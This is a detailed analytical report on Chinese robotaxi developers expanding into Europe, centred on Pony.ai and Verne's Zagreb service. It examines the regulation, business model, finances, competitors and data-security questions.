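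For now, local permission and technical readiness hold the service back far more than the EU limit does. The 30 cars that Verne plans to use in 2027 are 2% of the 1,500 allowed per model each year.

### Britain's separate system

Britain left the EU's approval system with Brexit, although EU vehicle rules still matter in Northern Ireland. Parliament passed Britain's own law, the Automated Vehicles Act, in May 2024. The Act lets the government authorise a car as self-driving if the car can travel safely and legally without a person watching the road or the controls. The car must drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver. A company, typically the manufacturer or the software developer, takes legal responsibility for how the car drives. If nobody on board has to be ready to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

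The Act also creates permits for automated passenger services, which suit robotaxis. A taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. Britain therefore also approves the car and permits the service separately, but one national law covers both.

The British government plans to have the whole system in force in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it said that small pilots of taxi- and bus-like services without a safety driver would start in spring 2026, earlier than planned. Baidu, the Chinese internet company, began testing in London in July 2026 with safety operators on board and hopes to carry the public in 2027, according to People's Daily's *Chinese autonomous taxi technology enters European markets* (2026).

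### Moves towards common rules

In June 2026, 18 EU countries signed a joint declaration of intent to set up large cross-border test areas for automated vehicles. People's Daily reported that they will work on common approval principles and coordinate how they issue permits, for both public transport and freight. China Daily's *Europe gives green light to driverless cars* (2026) earlier reported 17 signatories, including France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden.

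A declaration of intent is a political promise, and Verne can't use it to obtain a licence in another country. But it does address the right problem, because raising the limit of 1,500 cars a year would do little for an operator that still had to apply from scratch in each country.

The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted Regulation No. 185, a common technical standard for automated driving systems, at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026, according to the regulatory tracker GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The regulation covers cars, buses and lorries. Countries that apply a UN vehicle regulation generally recognise each other's approvals under it, so a manufacturer does not need separate approval in each country.

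Adoption at the UN leaves the EU limit in place until the EU writes the regulation into its own approval requirements and then opens unlimited production to robotaxis. But a shared standard removes one reason for delay, and in a 2024 presentation the Commission listed a UN regulation by 2026 among its aims. Regulation 185 concerns vehicle approval, so cities and national ministries would still decide who may run a service.

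Another UN proposal could remove one of the obstacles to Verne's two-seater. It would change the steering rules so that authorities could approve automated vehicles without manual controls, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025). The proposal was under formal review at the end of 2025.

### Nationality plays no part

None of these approval rules depends on the nationality of the car's manufacturer or the software's developer. EU type approval requires Volkswagen and BAIC alike to protect their cars against cyberattacks and to have a system for managing software updates. Britain's Act requires the responsible company to be reputable, financially sound and competent, with no separate test of nationality.

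Croatia comes closest, since it requires the operator to have its base in the country and remote operators to work there. Verne meets the first condition as a Croatian company, but Pony.ai could probably meet it too by setting up a Croatian subsidiary. These rules give an authority no grounds to refuse the Zagreb cars for having Chinese software. A separate proposal, the Cybersecurity Act 2, would allow suppliers to be excluded for that kind of reason.

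## Pony.ai's plan for 2,000 robotaxis in Europe and its growth abroad

On 14 August 2026, Pony.ai and Uber announced plans to put more than 2,000 robotaxis on European roads and to expand from Zagreb to four more cities. Pony.ai would supply the driving system, and Uber would handle booking, payment and customer service. Local fleet companies may run the cars from day to day, as Verne does in Zagreb.

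The Zagreb service was four months old at the time and probably had fewer than 30 cars.

### What is firm and what is only planned

The two companies committed to very little in public. In their announcement, *Pony.ai and Uber Expand Partnership to Deploy Over 2,000 Robotaxis in Europe* (2026), they described "plans to collaborate on the deployment" of the cars. They set no date for reaching 2,000 and did not name the four cities. They also did not specify who would pay for the cars, saying that funding and ownership "can sit with different partners depending on the market".

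Some press reports made the plan sound further along than it is. According to Tech.eu's *Uber ups robotaxi offensive in Europe, with partnership expansion*, the companies "are deploying" the cars in four cities. The plan covers five cities, counting Zagreb, and nearly all of the cars have yet to arrive.

By mid-November the partners had a service in Zagreb, road tests in Manchester and an announced plan for London. They had not named the other two cities. Splitting the 2,000 cars evenly would put 400 in each city, many times the number now in Zagreb.

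Pony.ai's filings and the press also differ over its total for all foreign markets. In its third-quarter results of 18 November, Pony.ai put its pipeline outside China at more than 4,000 robotaxis and said the agreements for them were under negotiation. The same day, 杨 (2026) reported in *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%*, on the Chinese news site DoNews, that Uber and other partners had already committed to deploying them.

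The filing is more reliable because Pony.ai is accountable to investors for what it writes there, and it would have every reason to report firm orders if it had them. Pony.ai also presents London and Manchester as part of the 4,000, so the 2,000 European cars are probably included. If so, the partners were still negotiating many of the contracts three months after the August announcement.

In May, Pony.ai was aiming for more than 1,000 cars abroad, with an overseas version of its latest model still to come, according to KrASIA's *Pony AI raises 2026 robotaxi targets as revenue growth accelerates*. That target had quadrupled by November, and in that time the company's only visible progress in Europe was in Zagreb and on the streets of Manchester.

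### London and Manchester

Pony.ai named London as a planned location for its robotaxis on 8 October and expected to start testing there "in the coming weeks", according to *Uber to bring Pony AI’s robotaxis to London network alongside Wayve* (Browning, 2026) on the transport news site Zag Daily. Earlier in the year, its chief executive, James Peng, had told the site that a launch date depended on "many moving parts". The company mentioned road tests only in Manchester in its November results, so the London tests had probably not begun by then.

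In London, Pony.ai would be one of several suppliers. Wayve, a British developer, has carried Uber passengers there since September in 15 modified Ford Mustangs, with a safety driver on board. Waymo is also testing in the city and hopes to start a driverless passenger service by the end of the year. Uber has less need of Pony.ai in London than in Zagreb, though Peng told Browning that "competition is great".

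Manchester is the first British city outside London where a company has announced tests for a robotaxi service. *Uber and Pony AI take robotaxis to Manchester* (Browning, 2026) reports that the cars are mapping the streets with safety drivers at the wheel and carry no passengers. Verne is also involved, which suggests that it wants to operate robotaxis for the partnership beyond Croatia. The companies have not said how many cars they are using or when a service might start.

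They also had no permission to run one. The British government opened applications for its driverless pilot scheme in May, but by mid-October Transport for Greater Manchester had received no application to operate driverless taxis. Pony.ai and Uber had not said whether they would apply.

### How the joint deployment model works

Verne uses a joint deployment model in Zagreb, which Pony.ai also calls a "co-built fleet". A carmaker such as BAIC builds the vehicle with Pony.ai's sensors and computers installed, and a partner buys it. In Guangzhou the buyer is Sunlight Mobility, a Chinese ride-hailing company, which agreed to fund an initial fleet, as Pony.ai announced in *PONY AI Inc. Partners with Sunlight Mobility to Adopt an Asset-Light Model*. ATBB, a Beijing company specialising in airport and business travel, has agreed to similar terms for China's largest cities, according to *Pony.ai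 Expands Robotaxi Commercialization With ATBB* (2026).

Pony.ai is first paid when it delivers the car. The partner then pays a licence fee for the driving software for as long as it uses the car. Pony.ai may also charge for running the service or take a share of the fares. According to an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026), the mix matters because a sale brings in money once, while the later payments depend on people using the cars.

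Pony.ai reported in *PONY AI Inc. Reports First Quarter 2026 Financial Results* (2026) that joint deployment with partners "such as OnTime Mobility and Verne" had begun to produce revenue in the first quarter of 2026. That quarter ended on 31 March, eight days before the public could book a ride in Zagreb, so Verne's payments can't have been a share of public fares. They were presumably for cars or preparation.

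If the cars stand idle, the partner bears the loss, as Verne would in Zagreb, and Pony.ai keeps the money from the sale. But Pony.ai loses the fees that depend on rides, and the partner is unlikely to order more cars.

A ban on the software would be worse for the partner than weak demand, because the cars could no longer work as robotaxis. The companies did not say in August who would bear that loss, or who would pay if Pony.ai stopped supporting the system. A European fleet company would need to settle both points before buying several hundred cars, particularly while the EU is considering a law that could exclude Chinese suppliers.

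### An illustrative example

The companies' announcements give no car prices or fares for Zagreb, so this example uses figures from China. Pony.ai wants the materials for its Chinese robotaxi, including the base car, battery and driving equipment, to cost less than 230,000 yuan (about $33,000) by mid-2027, according to *Pony AI Reports Record Quarterly Robotaxi Revenue*. In Guangzhou, each car brought in about 299 yuan (about $43) a day from some 23 rides, according to MarketBeat's *Pony AI Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

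Suppose a partner pays exactly $33,000 for a car, runs it every day for five years and then scraps it, and that Pony.ai's fee is 15% of fares. The five years and the 15% are assumptions, not published terms.

| Per car per year | Guangzhou level | Half as many rides | Guangzhou rides, fares four times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fares | $15,700 | $7,850 | $62,800 |
| One fifth of the car's price | $6,600 | $6,600 | $6,600 |
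| Pony.ai's fee | $2,350 | $1,200 | $9,400 |
| Left for running costs and profit | $6,750 | $50 | $46,800 |

If the number of rides halves, the partner has almost nothing left to pay for charging, insurance, cleaning and staff. Pony.ai's fee halves too, but it has already been paid for the car. At the Guangzhou level, Pony.ai would need 14 years of fees to match the $33,000 from the sale, nearly three times the car's assumed life. With fares four times as high, it would need three and a half years. This helps explain why Pony.ai says it is concentrating on high-fare markets abroad.

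High fares bring in little revenue without enough passengers, though. Verne's whole Zagreb fleet completed about 27 rides a day up to mid-October, barely more than a single car in Guangzhou, and Verne also had to pay a safety operator on each of these public rides.

The example understates the partner's costs in other ways too. The $33,000 is a target for the cost of materials, so a real price would have to cover assembly and probably a profit. A European buyer would also pay for shipping, import duty and changes to meet European rules.

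Pony.ai says that its cars in Guangzhou break even at about this level of income. According to Huxiu, the calculation covers the cost of the car, charging, maintenance, insurance, remote assistance and ground staff, but not research, head office or the cost of starting in a new city or country. Pony.ai presumably pays itself no licence fee, so a partner with the same income and costs would lose the amount of the fee unless it had cheaper cars or more rides.

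### Pony.ai's finances and fleet

Pony.ai is growing fast and losing a lot of money. These are the main figures from its third-quarter results, in millions of dollars:

| | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 25.4 | 44.6 |
| Robotaxi revenue | 6.7 | 17.8 |
| Self-driving truck revenue | 10.2 | 18.0 |
| Other technology sales | 8.6 | 8.9 |
| Gross profit | 4.7 | 7.9 |
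| Operating loss | 69.7 | 68.7 |
| Net loss | 61.6 | 136.3 |

Pony.ai's revenue rose by 75.2% and its robotaxi revenue by 165.4%, but its operating loss hardly changed. Its net loss more than doubled, mainly because its financial investments lost $77 million in value. Pony.ai did not disclose what these investments are, as the Chinese news site ifeng pointed out in *昔日明星科技股，跌掉四分之三* (2026). The operating loss is a better measure of whether robotaxis can be profitable because it excludes these investment losses.

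Pony.ai keeps about $18 of every $100 in revenue after the direct costs of its products and services. Its operating expenses, mostly research, were $76.6 million in the quarter. To cover them at the current margin, it would need about $430 million in quarterly revenue, nearly ten times its current level. The company therefore needs a better margin as well as more sales, and licence fees could help because supplying software to another car costs little.

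At the end of September 2026, Pony.ai had $1.15 billion in cash and similar holdings. It had used $78.2 million in the quarter, including investment in equipment, and at that rate the money would last until about the middle of 2030. In November 2025, analysts expected the company to become profitable by 2029, according to S&P Global (2025). That forecast assumed enormous revenue growth, to $2.6 billion by 2030. So far Pony.ai is ahead of the forecast on robotaxi revenue, having passed the $38 million predicted for 2026 in the first nine months of the year.

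The fleet has grown almost as quickly as robotaxi revenue. Pony.ai had about 1,160 robotaxis at the turn of the year and 2,768 on 30 September. It originally planned to have 3,000 by the end of 2026 (Caixin, *Pony AI Plans to Triple Robotaxi Fleet to 3,000 by 2026*, 2025), but raised the target to 3,500 in May. It still needed 732 more cars in the last quarter, which looks achievable because the fleet had grown by 793 from the 1,975 reported in August in *PONY AI Inc. Reports Second Quarter 2026 Financial Results* (2026).

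The cars in Pony.ai's reported fleet are not necessarily all carrying passengers. In May, the company reported a fleet of more than 1,700, explaining in a footnote that 1,776 cars "had been produced".

Pony.ai also wants robotaxi revenue for 2026 to reach 3.5 times the 2025 total of $16.6 million, or about $58 million. It made $38.4 million in the first nine months, so it would need about $19.7 million in the fourth quarter, about 11% more than in the third.

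### The European plan against these figures

A European fleet of 2,000 would be nearly three quarters as large as Pony.ai's entire fleet in September. Building the cars should not be the main difficulty, because Pony.ai and its carmakers would need about eleven months to produce 2,000 at the pace of the first nine months of 2026. The EU's limit of 1,500 cars per model per year would delay such a fleet only slightly.

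Pony.ai could also pay for the cars itself. At $33,000 each, 2,000 cars would cost $66 million, less than the company used up in the third quarter. Even at twice that price, they would take only about 11% of its reserves. It probably wants partners because they bear the loss if the cars stand idle and bring depots, staff and experience with local authorities. Pony.ai, with most of its employees in China, would otherwise have to build these up in each city.

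The plan would not make Pony.ai profitable on its own. Under the example's assumptions, 2,000 cars charging four times Guangzhou fares would bring in about $19 million in fees a year, while the company's operating expenses are more than $300 million. Europe is worth more to Pony.ai as evidence that its system works under foreign rules and that foreign partners will buy it.

### The sceptics' case

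Despite the growth, Pony.ai's American shares fell 7.3% on the day of the results and closed at $3.70, about a quarter of their price at the end of 2025, ifeng reported. Two Chinese analyses published the next day describe a specific worry about the business, though shares in a loss-making technology company can fall for many reasons.

Selling cars may make the business look healthier than demand for rides justifies. In the first nine months of 2026, Pony.ai's revenue from products rose by 124.5%, while revenue from services rose by 66.0%. Huxiu attributes the difference mainly to deliveries of robotaxis to partners. Partners can take over the financial risk of owning the cars, but Pony.ai still depends on people wanting rides. A partner that buys 100 cars and can't fill them will not buy another 100, so the growth could stop suddenly.

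Robotaxi deliveries account for less of this growth than Huxiu suggests. Nearly half of the nine-month increase in product revenue came in the first quarter, and Pony.ai attributed that quarter's increase mainly to sales of onboard computers for delivery vehicles, street sweepers and other robots. Deliveries to robotaxi partners became important later in the year.

Pony.ai's main answer to this worry is that revenue from fares rose by almost 400% in the third quarter. This partly answers it, because fares grew faster than robotaxi revenue as a whole and so must have made up a larger share of it than a year earlier. But Pony.ai did not publish how much fare revenue it earned, and ifeng noted that the results don't separate fares from car deliveries.

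If 2,300 cars, roughly the average fleet during the quarter, had each earned the Guangzhou figure of $43 a day, fares would have come to about $9 million, or about half of the $17.8 million in robotaxi revenue. Actual fares would be lower if many of the cars were not yet in service, and higher if each car now earns more than in 2025.

The company's other answer is licence fees, which 杨 describes as high-margin income that continues for the whole life of a car. The arrangement is too new to confirm this. Partners began buying cars under it only in the third quarter of 2025, and their fleets were still small when Longport, an investment platform, reported on it in 2026. Pony.ai's finance chief, Leo Wang, expected more revenue once partners put more cars into service in the second half of the year.

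The sceptics also doubt that Pony.ai can keep its partners from using rivals. Uber and other platforms work with several suppliers, and a competitor with lower support costs could win the next order. Tiancheng Lou, the chief technology officer, says that 100 robotaxis need only three staff for daily operations. That would be a strong selling point if it held in Europe, but Huxiu notes that Pony.ai has not fully explained whether the three include remote assistance and engineering support staff.

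Verne may provide the first European evidence of whether operators place repeat orders, since it will probably have to buy more cars to reach the 30 it plans to use in 2027. A second purchase after a year of carrying passengers would be better evidence for the model than another announcement about thousands of cars.

### Other markets abroad

By May 2026 Pony.ai was in nine countries and, by its own count, had services open to the public in four foreign markets: Croatia, Qatar, Singapore and South Korea. It hopes to be in more than 20 cities by the end of the year, about half of them outside China, according to *Pony AI Advances Dual Engine Strategy with Dubai Driverless Robotaxi Deployment*.

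These services differ widely. In Singapore, Pony.ai works with the transport company ComfortDelGro on a 12-kilometre route through the suburb of Punggol, linking housing estates with shops and a metro station. The route takes about 55 minutes, according to *Pony.ai's Singapore AV Deployment Enters By-Invite Rides, Advancing Dual-Engine Strategy* (2026). The service is closer to a small bus line than to a taxi that takes passengers wherever they choose within a zone. It opened to invited riders in April, and a month later Pony.ai was listing Singapore among its public markets.

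Pony.ai's other European project is in Luxembourg and does not involve Uber. In June Pony.ai announced that it was preparing a pilot there with Bolt, a European rival of Uber, and Stellantis, the carmaker that owns Peugeot, Fiat and Opel. People's Daily reported that Stellantis will supply a mid-size van designed for Level 4 driving, Bolt will contribute its experience of running a ride-hailing platform, and Pony.ai will provide the driving system. A restriction on Chinese-made cars would not affect this van, but one on Chinese driving software would affect it as much as the cars in Zagreb.

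Ron Zheng, a car industry consultant at Roland Berger, told the newspaper that Chinese developers' long-term prospects in Europe depend on how quickly they meet local rules and whether they form stable partnerships with European companies. He also said that they need local data to adapt their software to European roads. European regulators will want to know where that data goes.

In May, Pony.ai reported that it was starting to deploy driverless vehicles in Dubai and hoped to open a commercial service there during 2026. But the company did not mention any Gulf market when describing its overseas progress in its November results.

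The 2026 war on Iran may have delayed Pony.ai, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The company did not blame the war in its May or November results. According to Huxiu, Baidu doubled its Dubai fleet in the third quarter and expanded its operating area there, so the war can't have stopped all robotaxi projects in the city. Pony.ai's partnership with Uber in the Gulf was already behind schedule before 2026, and ordinary delays could explain the silence equally well.

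Pony.ai has signed a memorandum with Nvidia and the ride-hailing company inDrive to explore working together on robotaxis in Kazakhstan. It has not announced a fleet, a city or a start date.

### Why the United States is closed

Pony.ai can't expect to sell its system in the United States, even though it has a Californian arm. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on connected vehicles, which exchange data with outside systems. The rule bans the import and sale of passenger cars with connectivity or automated-driving software from companies linked to China or Russia. The software ban starts with model year 2027 cars, some of which went on sale during 2026. A ban on connectivity hardware starts with model year 2030.

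The rule also covers companies that the Chinese state does not own, if they are subject to Chinese jurisdiction. Pony.ai's founders control the votes and its parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands, but neither fact exempts it. Chinese-controlled carmakers also can't avoid the ban by building connected cars in America.

Some members of Congress want to go further. More than 100 of them, from both parties, wrote to President Trump in May 2026 about the data that connected cars collect. In July a Senate committee was due to vote on a bipartisan bill to shut Chinese vehicles out of the market and ban connected components and related technology, according to Kong (2026), in *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban*. Such a law would be harder to reverse than the existing Commerce Department rule, which a later administration could rewrite without Congress.

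From January 2027, China will require newly approved models with driver assistance to support continuous safety monitoring, data recording and remote management, Kong reported. American lawmakers see a security risk in the same kind of connection that China is requiring for safety.

The American ban makes Europe more important to Pony.ai, since it leaves few other large markets where passengers pay high fares. Expanding there now also fits official Chinese policy. On 10 September, nine Chinese agencies published a five-year plan for connected electric cars that prioritises foreign expansion by the country's carmakers and software companies, according to Gasgoo's *Pony.ai Officially Announces Expansion into London* (2026). The Zagreb service and the August agreement both came before the plan, so it can't have prompted them.

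## Momenta in Munich, Baidu in London and WeRide in Denmark

Like Pony.ai, three other Chinese developers are entering Europe through partners that already have customers there. Momenta began carrying Uber passengers in Munich in November 2026. Baidu is testing in London with Lyft, Uber's American rival. WeRide and GreenMobility, a Danish car-sharing company, plan to start a service in Denmark in the first half of 2027. Zagreb is ahead of all three because it has both paid rides and driverless rides, although the driverless rides are not yet paid.

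### Momenta in Munich

Momenta is based in Suzhou, near Shanghai, and also sells driver-assistance systems to carmakers. According to Momenta, 400,000 cars sold to customers already had its system when it announced the Munich tests in 2025. It was also running robotaxis in Shanghai and hoped to remove their safety operators by the end of that year.

The Munich trial opened on 18 November 2026 and covers much of the city's north, including the area around the Olympic Park. *Uber, Momenta launch Robotaxi pilot operation in Munich* (Monika, 2026) reports that customers register in the Uber app, which may then offer them a Momenta car when they request an UberX, Electric or Comfort ride. Rides are free, and every car has a safety operator on board.

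Rhein-Zeitung's *Robotaxis* (2026) describes the passengers as "selected" Uber customers. Both accounts could be right if anyone can register but Uber chooses who takes part. In that case, the trial is less open than the paid service in Zagreb.

The KBA, Germany's federal motor transport authority, has given Momenta a permit for Level 4 tests on urban roads throughout the country, including in Munich, which Momenta announced on 29 July. Developers previously had to apply in each city, according to 新浪汽车's *Momenta获得德国L4级道路测试许可* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Sina.

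Huang (2026) reports in *China's Momenta wins nationwide Level 4 testing permit in Germany* that Momenta is the first Chinese company with a nationwide permit for Level 4 testing in Germany. According to *Momenta Receives Nationwide L4 Testing Approval from the German KBA*, other companies also test in Germany, and the KBA publishes a list of the permits it has issued.

Momenta (2026) presents the permit as evidence that German regulation "rewards safety and capability, wherever they come from". This is consistent with European approval rules, which generally take no account of a developer's nationality. But the KBA has approved only supervised tests. Momenta would need further approvals to run a regular service, including one for the area where the cars operate.

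The permit probably also explains why there is an operator in every car. Germany grants a test permit only if someone can switch the driving system off at any time and override it on the spot, as Fischer (2025) explained in a presentation at the German Aerospace Center. The experimental vehicle Fischer discussed had no driver's seat, and the proposed solution was to add one for the tests. Croatia has been more permissive, since it let Verne and Pony.ai carry invited passengers during tests with nobody at the wheel.

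### Why the Munich rides are free

Momenta wants to charge for rides, but German law appears to prevent it. On 22 April 2026 its German subsidiary sent the transport ministry a position paper on the subject, according to an entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *(Teil)-kommerzielle Personenbeförderung für autonome Fahrzeuge innerhalb der Level-4 Erprobungsphase ermöglichen* (2026). The company wants the government to change the Road Traffic Act's section on testing so that developers can carry paying passengers during the test phase. It calls the current interpretation of the law a major obstacle.

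This makes charging for rides a poor measure of how advanced each service is. In both Munich and Zagreb, members of the public can ride in a car that drives itself while a trained person watches. Germany treats the ride as a test, while Croatia may treat it as an ordinary taxi ride, which Verne can charge for.

### Momenta's German partners, its cars and its data

Momenta is well connected in German industry. Its European headquarters are in Böblingen, near Stuttgart, and its German subsidiary belongs to the VDA, the German carmakers' association, according to the lobby register's entry on *Momenta Europe GmbH* (2026). Mercedes-Benz has been an investor since 2017, and Momenta supplies driver assistance for the models that Mercedes and BMW sell in China, 新浪汽车 reports. If the EU excluded Momenta from European roads, German carmakers could keep using its technology in China, but they might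 still fear Chinese retaliation or the loss of a useful partner.

Uber also owns part of Momenta, its technology supplier in Munich, whereas in Zagreb it has invested in the operator, Verne. Momenta raised about HK$6.8 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in July 2026, and set aside about a fifth of this for its robotaxi business. Uber increased its holding at the time to about 1.19 million shares, worth some $45 million.

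Momenta did not name the cars' model or owner when it announced the permit, and Monika does not name them in her report on the launch. The maker matters because a restriction on Chinese-made cars would not stop a European car with Chinese software, such as Pony.ai's Stellantis van in Luxembourg.

Momenta's cars record faces, number plates and locations, and EU law restricts the transfer of such data to other countries. The company has prepared for European data rules. Since 2021 it has built up data holdings outside China, invested in data centres and set up local companies and research teams, according to Gasgoo's *Chinese Robotaxis Expand Overseas, Face Scrutiny from European Passengers* (2026). With European data centres Momenta could store the Munich recordings locally, but it did not commit to doing so when it announced its permit.

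Gasgoo also presents the KBA permit as evidence of good data compliance. This argument is weak because Momenta itself describes the permit as a judgement on the safety of its driving.

### Baidu in London

Baidu runs its robotaxis under the name Apollo Go. Its London tests began on 28 July 2026 in Brent, a borough in the north-west, with safety operators in the cars. Its partner is Freenow, a European taxi app owned by Lyft. Telecompaper's *Baidu, Lyft start testing autonomous ride-hailing platform in London* reports that the two companies hope to carry the public from 2027 if regulators agree.

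The car is Baidu's Apollo RT6, which the partners showed in London on 22 October. Lyft will run the booking platform and daily operations, while Baidu will supply the cars and technical support, according to EconoTimes' *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (2026). Lyft would do the work that Uber and Verne share in Zagreb. It is unclear who will own the cars, because "supply" could mean that Baidu sells, leases or keeps them.

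Baidu and Lyft also aim to launch a commercial service without operators in 2027, according to *Baidu teste ses robotaxis à Londres avant 2027* (Tessier, 2026). This is ambitious, because Britain's full approval system is not due until the second half of that year, and an earlier start would depend on the government's pilot scheme. Tests with a safety driver are much easier to arrange, since Britain generally requires no special permit for them.

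Once the service opens, Freenow will offer both human drivers and robotaxis, according to *Robotaxi伦敦大战打响 百度Lyft加入测试* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site 中财网. An app with both can start with a few robotaxis, as Uber has done in Zagreb, because customers still get a ride when no robotaxi is free.

Uber may also be involved with Baidu in London. TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026) names both Uber and Lyft as partners in its headline, but Dent's *Lyft and Baidu start testing robotaxis in London* (2026) mentions only Lyft and Freenow. If Uber is involved, Baidu would be its third supplier in London, alongside Wayve and Pony.ai.

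Baidu's European plans extend beyond London. In 2025 it agreed with Lyft to bring Apollo Go to several European cities and announced tests in Switzerland.

### WeRide in Denmark

The Danish project is the least advanced of the four. It is planned to start in the first half of 2027, so there is no passenger experience to compare with Zagreb's yet. Similar plans have been delayed, including Uber and Pony.ai's in the Gulf.

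WeRide began a pilot in Switzerland in January 2025 and started testing a driverless shuttle in France soon afterwards, according to Engadget's *Uber and partner Momenta will start testing robotaxis in Europe next year*. It has also supplied Uber's robotaxis in Dubai. These projects make the Danish plan more credible, though running a shuttle on a fixed route is easier than running a taxi across a whole district.

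GreenMobility could play a role like Verne's. As a car-sharing company, it already knows how to charge, clean, repair and insure a fleet spread around a city, and it has an app and paying customers. If it bought the cars, it would also take on the same financial risks as Verne, but it is unclear whether it will.

### The four projects compared

"Unclear" in this table means that the companies' main announcements and the press coverage cited here do not settle the point.

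| | Zagreb | Munich | London | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving system | Pony.ai | Momenta | Baidu | WeRide |
| Car | Arcfox Alpha T5, made by BAIC BJEV | Unclear | Baidu's Apollo RT6 | Unclear |
| Owner of the cars | Verne | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Permission | Probably held by Verne | Test permit held by Momenta | Approval still needed for public rides | Unclear |
| Where data is kept | Croatian bill does not require local storage | Unclear, despite investment in data centres | Unclear | Unclear |
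| Safety operator | On paid rides, but not on invited test rides | On every ride | In the test cars | Unclear |
| Does the public pay? | Yes | No, rides are free | No public rides yet | No service yet |

In each of these projects, as in Zagreb, a Chinese developer supplies the driving system and a partner from elsewhere supplies the customers. The developers need such partners because few Europeans have heard of the Chinese companies and even fewer have their apps. The arrangement lets Uber and Lyft offer robotaxis without developing a driving system.

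The Zagreb service differs from the others because a local company, Verne, owns the cars and deals with the regulators. In Munich, Momenta holds the permit itself. If something went wrong in Zagreb, the Croatian authorities would first turn to Verne, which is under their jurisdiction and whose business depends on its permission to operate. The German authorities would turn to Momenta, which has a German subsidiary but is headquartered in China. Verne's role gives Croatia more control over the service, but not over the software, which comes from Pony.ai.

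Ownership and data are the aspects least is known about, and they matter a great deal in the security debate. Passengers can't see where the recordings go, although they can easily see whether there is an operator in the car and what the ride costs.

### Waymo, Wayve and MOIA

European cities that don't want a Chinese system have three main alternatives, and all of them were at an early stage in late 2026.

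Waymo has the most experience with driverless taxis outside China. It has been testing in London since April and hopes to open a driverless passenger service there by the end of the year. In Munich it was still mapping the streets in November, and it doesn't plan to open to the public until late 2027, Gasgoo reports.

The British developer Wayve runs a London service with Uber that still has safety drivers. The service is at about the same stage as Momenta's in Munich and ahead of Baidu's in London.

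MOIA, a Volkswagen subsidiary, has been testing its vans with passengers in Hamburg since mid-July, according to the German digital industry association Bitkom (2026). The vans use a driving system from Mobileye, Verne's original supplier. The vans and their operator are German, but MOIA depends on a foreign supplier for the driving system, as Verne does.

On 1 June 2026 Uber and Autobrains, an Israeli developer, announced a robotaxi programme for Munich that uses Nvidia's technology, according to AutoTechInsight's *Uber and Autobrains partner to launch Level 4 robotaxi program in Munich*. The programme would give Uber a non-Chinese supplier in the city as well as a Chinese one.

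The choice therefore depends heavily on the city. In London, Waymo, Wayve and two Chinese developers are testing or preparing to test. Munich could have Momenta, Waymo and Autobrains by the end of 2027. Zagreb has only Pony.ai, and the non-Chinese companies have concentrated on larger and richer cities. Verne could try to persuade one of them to come, but a developer with limited staff and cars has good reason to start where there are more passengers and higher fares.

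Robotaxis would do little for now to ease Europe's driver shortage, which Gasgoo cites as a reason for smaller cities to adopt them now. An international road transport association counted about 105,000 unfilled jobs for bus and coach drivers in Europe in 2023 and expects more than 275,000 by 2028. But a car that carries one or two people can't replace a bus, and a robotaxi with a safety operator needs as many staff on board as an ordinary taxi.

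The market is also still small enough for latecomers to enter. Gasgoo cites a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey of 100,000 to 400,000 shared autonomous vehicles in Europe by 2035, in a market worth $20 billion to $70 billion a year. Pairing the low ends and the high ends of these ranges gives roughly $175,000 to $200,000 per vehicle a year, about three times what a car would earn with as many rides as in Guangzhou at four times the fare. The forecast may well be too optimistic, but even a much smaller market would have far more vehicles than the fleets of 2026, and most of the contracts would still be open.

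A city willing to wait a year or two can probably avoid Chinese software, but software from outside the EU is much harder to avoid. Waymo is American, Mobileye and Autobrains are Israeli, and Wayve, the only European developer among them, is also based outside the EU.

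## What a robotaxi records and who can reach it from outside

A robotaxi has to record the street to drive through it. Pony.ai has published a lot about the equipment in its cars but much less about what happens to the recordings.

### Sensors, computer and map

Gasgoo's *Pony.ai unveils seventh-generation Robotaxis at AUTO SHANGHAI 2025* (2025) lists 34 sensors in Pony.ai's seventh-generation system: nine lidars, 14 cameras, four radars, four microphones, two water sensors and a collision sensor. Pandaily's *Pony.ai Robotaxi* (2025) gives the same total for a fleet that includes the Arcfox Alpha T5, so the Zagreb cars presumably carry the same set.

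The sensors make up for each other's weaknesses. Cameras can read signs and traffic lights but work poorly in glare or darkness. Lidar measures shapes and distances precisely but can't detect the colour of a traffic light, and radar gives a coarse picture but still works in rain. Cameras matter most for privacy because they capture recognisable faces and number plates. The microphones could matter too, but it is unclear whether they are inside the cabin or outside, where they could detect sirens.

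Four Nvidia chips in the car process all this. Together they can perform about 1,016 trillion operations a second, according to ChinaEVHome's *Pony.ai Debuts Seventh-Gen Robotaxi with 1016 TOPS, Cuts Cost 70%* (2025). Pony.ai writes in its annual report, the *Overseas Regulatory Announcement*, that the chips check each other's results and that one can take over if another fails.

The car also uses a high-definition map, which shows lanes, kerbs and signs far more precisely than a phone map does. It can work out exactly where it is by comparing the map with what its sensors detect. Streets change, so someone has to keep the map up to date, and the cars' own recordings are the obvious source of updates.

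Pony.ai also uses data from real driving in PonyWorld, the simulator in which it trains its software. The company says it continues to refine the simulator with data from tens of millions of kilometres on the road. It therefore has a commercial reason to want recordings from every new city, though this doesn't prove that it uses those from Zagreb.

### Remote assistance and updates

Verne's chief executive, Pejković, said during a filmed ride that the car can drive without the internet (Juurikas, 2026, *Verne robotaxi service launches for PUBLIC in Zagreb with 9 robotaxis*). It does need a connection to receive bookings and to ask for help.

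When a driverless car cannot determine how to proceed, it contacts a remote assistant, who picks an answer such as "yes, you can pass". Pejković confirmed Pony.ai's account that the assistant cannot take over the driving. Pony.ai argues that this limit improves security, because relying less on remote control gives intruders fewer opportunities. The argument is reasonable, but the limit is a design choice, and Pony.ai could presumably add remote driving later. Juurikas notes that Tesla can drive its robotaxis remotely at low speed.

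An over-the-air update, which changes the car's software over a wireless network, gives the sender much more power than remote assistance does. It could change how a robotaxi brakes, what it records and where it sends the recordings. Pony.ai presumably updates the Zagreb cars this way. It is unclear whether Verne has to approve updates first, or whether anyone outside Pony.ai tests them.

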